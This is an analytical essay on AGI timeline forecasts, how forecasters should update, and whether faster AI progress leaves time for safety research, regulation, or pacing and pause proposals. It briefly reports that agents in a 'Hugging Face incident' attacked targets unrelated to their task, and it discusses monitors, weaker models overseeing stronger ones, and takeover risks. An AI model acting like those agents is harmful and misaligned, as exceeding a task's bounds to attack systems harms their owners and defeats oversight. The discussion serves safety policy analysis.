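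Newspapers reported this as a postponement of doomsday. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years, from 2027. The group objected that such reports compared the year it had previously considered most likely with its new median. Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, so the reported delay was roughly right by luck. The more serious error was implying that the group had once been confident of 2027.

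In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said many others had also moved their forecast dates later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

The dates moved earlier again within three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in April that METR had revised its time horizons and that new models had kept up the fast trend since 2024. They now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The group gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting earlier dates than its own for automated AI research.

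The August change was smaller. It partly reflected the new methods based on uplift and revenue, and perhaps the new assumption of no deliberate slowdown. The forecasts moved much more in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from the end of 2028 to 2027, and Lifland's from about 2030 to 2027.

### Marking the scenario's predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared how fast each quantity in the scenario had moved with how fast they had predicted it would (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

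The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on the baseline. The 66% is relative to a curve the group had published, which contained an error, and the 104% is relative to a path its model could actually produce.

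The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%. The authors preferred the first method, even though it gave them a lower grade.

In July they raised the grade to about 75% as more data came in, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had fallen well short of, which may explain part of the improvement. They also recorded some misses. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and leading AI companies were less secure than the scenario's company.

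Progress at 65% rather than 75% of the scenario's pace would delay the forecast by only about four months. The scenario reaches full automation of coding about 21 months after publication. That would take 32 months at 65% of the pace, until the end of 2027, and 28 months at 75%, until August 2027. Both calculations assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace throughout.

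Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. One author replied that company revenue, a better sign of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The criticism was still sound, because everything later in the scenario depends on the speed-up of research.

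Yet critics of the scenario who extrapolated would have been most wrong here. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. A quantity that accelerates can lag far behind a prediction and then quickly overtake it, so how last year's pace compared with the forecast is weak evidence about how next year's will.

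Forecasters outside the group made similar errors on 2025. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasting benchmark scores too high should not make forecasters as a whole change their views much. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal.

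### The crowd's long fall

The forecasting site Metaculus shows a different pattern. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its users' typical forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 (around 2070) to five years away by early 2025 (around 2030). Much of the fall was sudden. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date for a demanding version of AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within one year.

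The median eventually stopped falling, and by February 2026 it was 2033, about two years later than it had been a year before. The question's definition is awkward because it requires robotic skills but not the ability to work independently for long periods or make scientific discoveries. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI, and the people answering in 2025 were not necessarily those who had answered in 2020.

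Academics' forecasts moved in the same direction. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest. In the next survey, in 2023, their median date for AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

Lifland's median also moved earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. He says he started with a rule of thumb that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates, and in 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two major benchmarks.

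### When changing a forecast is a fault

If forecasters know that next month's evidence will make an early date look more likely, they should raise its probability today. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* states that good Bayesians, people who revise their beliefs according to the laws of probability, shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is.

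The rule concerns the average change, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the next batch of evidence will either raise this to 70% or lower it to 40%. The forecast is consistent if the rise has a one-in-three chance, because a third of 70 plus two-thirds of 40 is 50. A move towards later dates is then twice as likely as a move towards earlier ones, but half as large.

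A long drift in one direction is therefore suspicious but not conclusive. If each of Lifland's five changes between 2021 and April 2025 had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way about one time in 16. The fall in the Metaculus forecast is harder to justify. Several real surprises came in a row, including ChatGPT, and the crowd seems to have responded with a series of smaller corrections. After the first few surprises, it could have concluded that it was generally underestimating AI and made one large correction.

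Kokotajlo came close to admitting the same fault in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information suggesting somewhat earlier dates and expected his next update to be in that direction, but he left his median unchanged. Unless he also saw a small chance of a large move in the other direction, he should have changed his median immediately. FutureSearch's writer admitted in April to a similar sense of which way the next update would go. Both were right about the direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that people who changed their forecasts in November were often just correcting an earlier failure to update.

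Forecasters who move their dates in both directions avoid this charge, but they may be overreacting. FutureSearch compared published forecasts by leading researchers and found that most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, many moved later and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. In a separate retrospective, FutureSearch says that three *AI 2027* authors drifted towards its own more cautious dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back". Forecasters who change direction at the same time may be responding to the same evidence or to each other.

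Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives reason to suspect the second. He had made a video explaining why experts' dates were getting later, but by the time he published it, the dates were getting earlier. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he compared them to powerful alien tools. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been climbing at about the same rate since September 2024. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* likewise describes AI getting steadily more useful while sentiment swung noisily.

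To test whether a forecast has moved too much, add up the squares of all its changes. If the forecaster starts at probability p and follows the rule above until the answer is known, the total should be p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for p = 50%. Dropping from 50% to 30% and returning to 50% adds 0.08, which is unremarkable. A forecaster who made that round trip every year would pass 0.25 in the fourth year, with the question still open, and would probably be reacting to the prevailing mood rather than to evidence.

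Judged this way, the AI Futures Project's record is mixed. The December move mostly corrected mistakes in a model, which is a good reason to change a date but little evidence about AI. The April move followed new measurements. The November move was large, but it followed a large surprise, since even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by then at under 4%. A forecaster who had given 90% to the model behind that forecast and 10% to a rival that put the chance at 40% should have raised the rival to slightly more than 50% after seeing the speed-up. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, the real shift should be smaller, but barely moving would have been hard to defend.

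### When the date passes and nothing happens

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord used as an example, shows how a missed date should change a forecast. It gave TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. Suppose he had kept that forecast and TED-AI had not arrived by the end of 2028.

He would have expected this, having given it a 73% chance. The earlier dates, to which he had given 27%, have now passed, so the probabilities for later dates must be divided by 0.73 to add up to 100%. The chance of arrival in 2029 or 2030 therefore rises from 23% to 23/73, or about 32%. That is now also the chance of arrival by the end of 2030, which has fallen from 50% because two of the years in which it could have happened have passed.

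The median moves too. Half of the remaining 73% is 36.5%, so the new median falls where the original curve reached 63.5%. Ord divides the forecast by presidential term and puts 63% before January 2033, so the median would move from the end of 2030 to early 2033. At the start of 2026 it was almost five years away, and three years later it would still be about four years away. Each later median follows from the original curve, though anyone who saw only the medians would think the forecaster kept postponing the same prediction.

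This calculation assumes that the curve was sound, but the miss is also some evidence that it wasn't. Suppose someone trusted Kokotajlo and a rival equally, and the rival gave only a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo had given a 73% chance that 2028 would end without arrival, and the rival 95%, so after the miss, trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to about 43%. If he had given a 90% chance of arrival by then, it should fall to about 10%. A miss therefore counts more against a forecaster who put more probability on arrival by that date.

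AI's capabilities by then would matter more than the missed date. If time horizons had stopped growing in 2027, the forecaster should move the date well past early 2033. If AI was by then doing nearly all research without help, the forecaster might reasonably choose an earlier date than that.

### The cost of naming a year

In the Forethought essay, Ord observes that most people hear a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. Because many people know *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, he expects some of them to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes uneventfully.

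In August 2025, after many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been disproved. But *AI 2027* was only four months old, and none of the dangerous events it predicted were due yet. Wiblin also points out that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in capabilities. Slower progress than the scenario predicted was a reason to move the dates later, as the forecasters did, but it could not show that the danger was imaginary.

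Forecasters deserve some of the blame for the misunderstanding. The group put a year in the scenario's title, and it concedes that it did not report its old medians very prominently. Companies have been vaguer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that something similar would almost certainly exist by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of the company's statements sounded like a probability above 50% and others did not. A miss in 2027 would count much more heavily against the company if it meant a probability above 50%.

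It can still be right to warn people about an event that probably won't happen by a given date. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also think it credible that it won't. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. In general, a precaution that works is worth taking if the size of the harm multiplied by its probability is greater than the burden of the precaution. If the harm is 20 times as bad as the precaution, any chance above 5% is enough.

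The aeroplane example understates the difficulty of taking precautions, because a passenger can usually take another flight. Evacuating a town is expensive, and so is holding back a technology that people want. Critics who think precautions against AI would cost a great deal, or wouldn't work, can consistently demand a higher probability before acting, but a probability below one half isn't a sufficient objection by itself.

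Warnings of this kind will usually look like false alarms. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years passing without one is still 59%. Someone who gave a correct warning every January would by then have seemed wrong five times, and listeners might ignore the sixth warning. Because AI might arrive late, Ord favors avoiding claims that would discredit the speaker if it did. Critics will find it harder to treat a forecast year as a promise if the forecaster gives a probability with it and says in advance how an uneventful year would change that probability.

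If the November forecast misses, it will be harder to excuse than the original scenario, because this time the forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down and 2027 passes without a SAR, that will neither confirm nor refute the forecast, but critics may well count it as another failed prediction.

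## Whether a faster pace leaves less time for safety work

Premise 3 of the argument that time is running out is that safety measures will not speed up as much as AI does. Whether that is true depends on how much safety work AI can speed up and how much has to wait for people.

### Speeding up half the work

Suppose a safety programme takes four years. Half of it is coding and experiments, which AI makes three times as fast. The other half is work that AI cannot hurry, such as persuading a legislature. The first half shrinks from two years to eight months, the second still takes two years, and the whole programme takes 2.7 years. As with a researcher whose coding speeds up, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, a programme that used to take L years takes

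L × ((1 − s) + s/k)

The table applies this formula to the four-year programme.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Three times as fast | Twelve times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 75% | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

If AI triples the speed of three-quarters of the work instead of half, the programme finishes eight months sooner. It would save the same eight months if AI still sped up only half of the work but made that half instant.

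Now suppose the dangerous milestone was five years away, which left the programme a year to spare. If the pace of AI progress then doubles, only 2.5 years remain. Without AI's help, the programme would finish a year and a half late. If AI triples the speed of half the work, it finishes two months late. AI's help removes most of the delay, but the programme still misses a milestone it would have met at the slower pace.

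The example overstates how much AI would help, because it assumes that the help is available from the first day, but the most useful AI arrives last. An AI that could replace the best safety researchers would probably appear at about the same time as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is when people would need the results of the safety research. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* makes this point about a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. People would then have little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrived.

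A faster pace shortens this period too. If AI becomes a very good safety researcher 10 index points before the milestone, people have about nine months to use it when the index rises 14 points a year, and a little over four months when it rises 28. A company could run twice as many AI researchers in the shorter period, but that helps only with work it can divide among them. Forethought adds that the most viable safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works less well when each model is far more capable than the last.

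### What AI does for safety research today

In its September report, OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, and says it is making strong progress towards building one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that self-improving AI might produce a breakthrough in AI safety. But OpenAI warns that nobody can assume safety research will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

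At OpenAI, documented weeks of human work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other projects, and says that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. The figure therefore shows how quickly a company can expand safety work after a scare, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds that work up. Results may have grown by less than 77%, because new staff need time to learn and some problems are hard to divide. If results rose with the square root of effort, they would have grown by 33%.

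No company seems to have published a direct comparison of how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. The closest evidence is OpenAI staff's accounts of where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers in safety and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, credited people with all the core ideas. Researchers who work on the initial training said they had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. AI may therefore already contribute more ideas to making models capable than to making them safe. This evidence is weak because it relies on staff recollections and because post-training makes models more capable as well as safer.

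Judging by OpenAI's success rates, AI can speed up some parts of safety research more than others. Agents are good at monitoring training runs, but they succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. Safety researchers need these environments for their tests. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test an experimental tool in one day instead of several. But agents are still poor at planning experiments and judging research, and their work can need a lot of correction even when it looks finished.

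Such hidden mistakes are probably worse in safety research, because a faulty safety test may find nothing wrong, whereas a faulty experiment on capabilities will often produce a disappointing score. People therefore have to check the work, and checking is part of the half that AI does not speed up. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the six months to July.

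### Waiting for understanding

Some safety research depends on new insights, which extra labour does not reliably speed up. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a 2023 breakthrough in which researchers found that particular combinations of artificial neurons seemed to represent single concepts. There were far too many combinations for people to label, so the researchers had smaller AIs label them.

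By 2024 and 2025, this picture was much less clear. Different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. A combination that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. AI had taken over the labelling, but people still needed a year or two to discover that many of the labels meant less than they had thought.

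A better idea can also suddenly shorten this kind of work. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the earlier evidence and that most neurons in large models have one main function after all. If so, models may be much easier to understand than researchers had feared. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important advance, but he thinks some of the reaction was overexcited and that the result does not mean interpretability will soon be solved.

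Anthropic's interpretability team has shortened its lead time by changing its goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. The team had found a complete explanation difficult but had made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses.

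The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence, so the quicker route produces a weaker safeguard, at least for now. Eighteen months may also be too long. A project that started in December 2026 and took the full 18 months would finish in June 2028, but Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027.

### The speed of law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies.

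The European Union's AI Act has moved more slowly than that. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, were supposed to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Both dates are later than some forecasts of SAR, including the July or September 2027 that Lifland and colleagues get by extrapolating AI's research taste.

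Europe still has some legal protection against loss of control until then, because other parts of the Act already apply and are more relevant to that danger than the high-risk duties, which mainly protect people's safety and rights when others use AI to make decisions about them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* However, the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it is unclear how far these powers would apply to a SAR that a company used only internally.

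The Act's history also shows that legal lead times can vary a lot. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. Legislators can evidently move fast when a deadline is close, although delaying a duty is easier than agreeing on a new one. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. AI could probably help draft the standards, but the responsible committees would still have to agree on them.

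Another way to shorten lead times is to start with imperfect safety practices. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thought that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. Karnofsky therefore recommended that AI companies release safety practices early and improve them with experience, as they do with their products. An example is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a certain precaution if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

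A rough commitment of this kind can be ready in months, so a faster pace may rule out mature risk management and still leave time for something useful. But outsiders cannot easily tell an early version from an empty one. Karnofsky suggests judging companies by how often they revise their commitments and whether they eventually answer the questions those commitments leave open.

Agreements between states may take longer still, because each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. If the two governments did this before they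 wanted a binding agreement, they would not have to wait for the technical work later. AI could help design the checks, but each government would still have to decide whether to let the other's inspectors in.

### Slowing AI down

Governments and companies can also gain time by slowing AI progress. In the earlier example, cutting the pace from 28 points a year to 14 puts a milestone 2.9 years away instead of 1.4, which leaves enough time for a law that takes two years. This is the purpose of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it.

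The idea of delaying AI for safety is a few years old. An open letter in 2023 asked companies to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* suggested a conditional version, in which developers would pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

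The proposal gained much more support after Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. His first reason for the call was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

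The essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
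3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support. Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, and argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways worth studying. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

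If that is right, some safety research cannot start until models are capable enough to misbehave in the relevant ways. Extra time just before models become dangerous is then worth more than the same amount of time years earlier. But a company could abuse this argument by using it every year to put off slowing down until its next models give researchers even more to study.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day period, which it may lengthen.

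As long as new models take months to build, a wait of this length has little effect, because the company can keep using the previous model. The wait matters much more if self-improvement becomes very fast. If each generation builds the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however quickly the AI works, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26 and so barely limits the pace.

Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A short delay can therefore give a company time for a good deal of work that it already knows how to do. But six weeks is much less than the one or two years Amodei had asked for.

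### The case for a pause

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a SAR. If one is coming in 2027, they think companies should pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

A pause has one clear advantage over a slowdown, which is that it can last until the safeguards are ready. A slowdown helps only if they are ready by the later date, and nobody knows how long it will take to align a SAR. Being open-ended also makes a pause harder to agree to, since nobody can promise companies or governments that it will end.

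In AI Futures Project's policy scenario *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before they introduce serious regulation at home. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might do better to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement. Domestic rules should take less time to introduce because they don't need another government's consent.

Some politicians want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects both a ban and a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came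 to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if they could not. The objection is strong because the disagreement between pacing and pausing depends on this point. A slowdown is enough if operational care can make AI safe within a year or two, but it may only postpone failure if alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made.

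### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to either proposal is that China would catch up. In April, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead at about seven months, based on roughly ten times as much computing power. If that is still right and Chinese companies kept their present pace, American companies could pause for seven months before China caught up. Going at half speed would also gain them only seven months, because China would catch up after 14 months, when American AI would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. On these assumptions, the United States acting alone cannot get Amodei's year or two without losing its lead.

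Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. The AI Futures Project argues that a slower American pace would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than it looks, since catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of models, and stopping rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones.

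Racing ahead might not preserve an American company's lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if such a company trained a SAR in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. A company that slowed down to improve its security could therefore end up with a larger usable lead than one that did not.

These replies make a unilateral slowdown of several months seem tolerable. They are less convincing for a delay of years, which would probably require China's agreement. The political signs in September were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments now have a dialogue on AI, but that is far short of accepting limits that each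 can check.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough for training to resume. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. Much of that research could plausibly make models more useful too, so the exemption may be large.

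A further difficulty is that when a company restricts work on one model, computing power can shift to others, as happened at OpenAI in August. Early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* observes that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

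The restriction was not a complete failure, because its purpose was to secure one dangerous model, and a regulator may want work to move to weaker models. But researchers can often develop a training method on a weaker model and later use it on a stronger one. A rule meant to slow the whole frontier would therefore have to cover both the restricted model and the computing power that the restriction frees up.

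Any limit also needs a measure of capability that companies can share. OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts held-out text after its initial training. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little by this measure, although almost three years separate them, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit based on this measure alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

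Amodei proposes to solve the enforcement problem by putting outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see training dates, computing records and how staff use new models. This would address much of Tech Trenches' complaint. However, Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz also doubts that the law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Enforcement is probably feasible for crude rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, but much harder for rules that require judging what research is for.

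### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, which harms people even if nobody can identify them in advance. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits that a delay would only postpone. If someone counts the benefits of advanced AI over the next 50 years and values each year equally, a one-year delay loses about 2% of the total. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points. It would easily do so if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and if the risk is anything like the 10% that Paul Christiano gives for a takeover next year.

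The calculation leaves out that the people who die during the delay are not the people who enjoy the later benefits. It also assumes that companies would use the time well and that the delay would not create new dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that last assumption. They argue that drastic interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, whose main downsides are familiar ones such as inequality. Someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely will therefore expect a pause to do little good and a lot of harm.

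### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the related position that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

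If they are right, a faster rise in capability takes away less time for safety work than the countdown to a SAR suggests. A safeguard for AI in hospitals has to be ready when hospitals start to rely on AI, which may be many years after a company builds a good enough model. In the earlier example, a two-year law came 0.6 years too late for a milestone 1.4 years away. If slow adoption delayed the harm until five years after the milestone, the same law would come more than four years before the harm.

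The extra time exists only for harms that depend on adoption, and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on it. For dangers of this kind, Kapoor and colleagues mainly recommend resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and failures whatever their source. Much of this work, such as securing important computer systems, would be useful on almost any timeline. But it also depends on slow-moving organisations, so their view gives little reason to delay it.

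Another part of their argument supports premise 3. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Capabilities research and safety research both involve both kinds of task, but a company can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, while deciding whether it will stay safe in untested situations takes much more judgement. As long as this gap remains, AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

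## Whether rapid progress makes the public heed warnings

Premise 5 of the argument that time is running out is that the speed of AI progress should make the public more willing to heed warnings. This could be true even if nobody reacts that way. People could also become more worried for reasons unrelated to speed.

How much fast progress should change a reasonable person's mind depends on what each side predicted. Suppose someone gives the warnings a 10% chance of being right, then sees progress that is twice as likely if the warnings are right as if they are wrong. That person should now give them a chance of about 18%. But sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly and dispute only the consequences, so fast progress is hardly evidence against them. Fast progress is a good reason to believe that AI will soon be very capable, but a much weaker reason to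 believe that people will lose control of it.

It is harder to say whether people heed warnings, because heeding them can mean several things. People may know that experts fear a catastrophe without worrying about one themselves. They may worry but oppose any particular law, or support a law but vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

### Telling people a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people become more concerned when they are told that transformative AI will arrive sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.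 Each of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about losing their jobs, and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, worker retraining, a universal basic income and more funding for AI research.

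In general, shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for the basic income, the limits or the retraining. Taken together, the three groups that received a date were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

The UC Merced press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but that only the 2060 forecast raised that worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more credible than an imminent date. So if a nearer date had any effect on anxiety, it was small. The 2060 result does not show that distant dates are more frightening, because two groups can give nearly the same answers and only one of them pass the threshold for statistical significance.

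The experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of up to 5.6 points. If a date had changed many people's minds, the experiment would probably have detected it.

A more serious limitation is that participants barely changed their views on when job losses would come. The experiment therefore shows that a forecast in a short text does little to convince people that job losses are near. It provides much less evidence of how people would behave if they were convinced.

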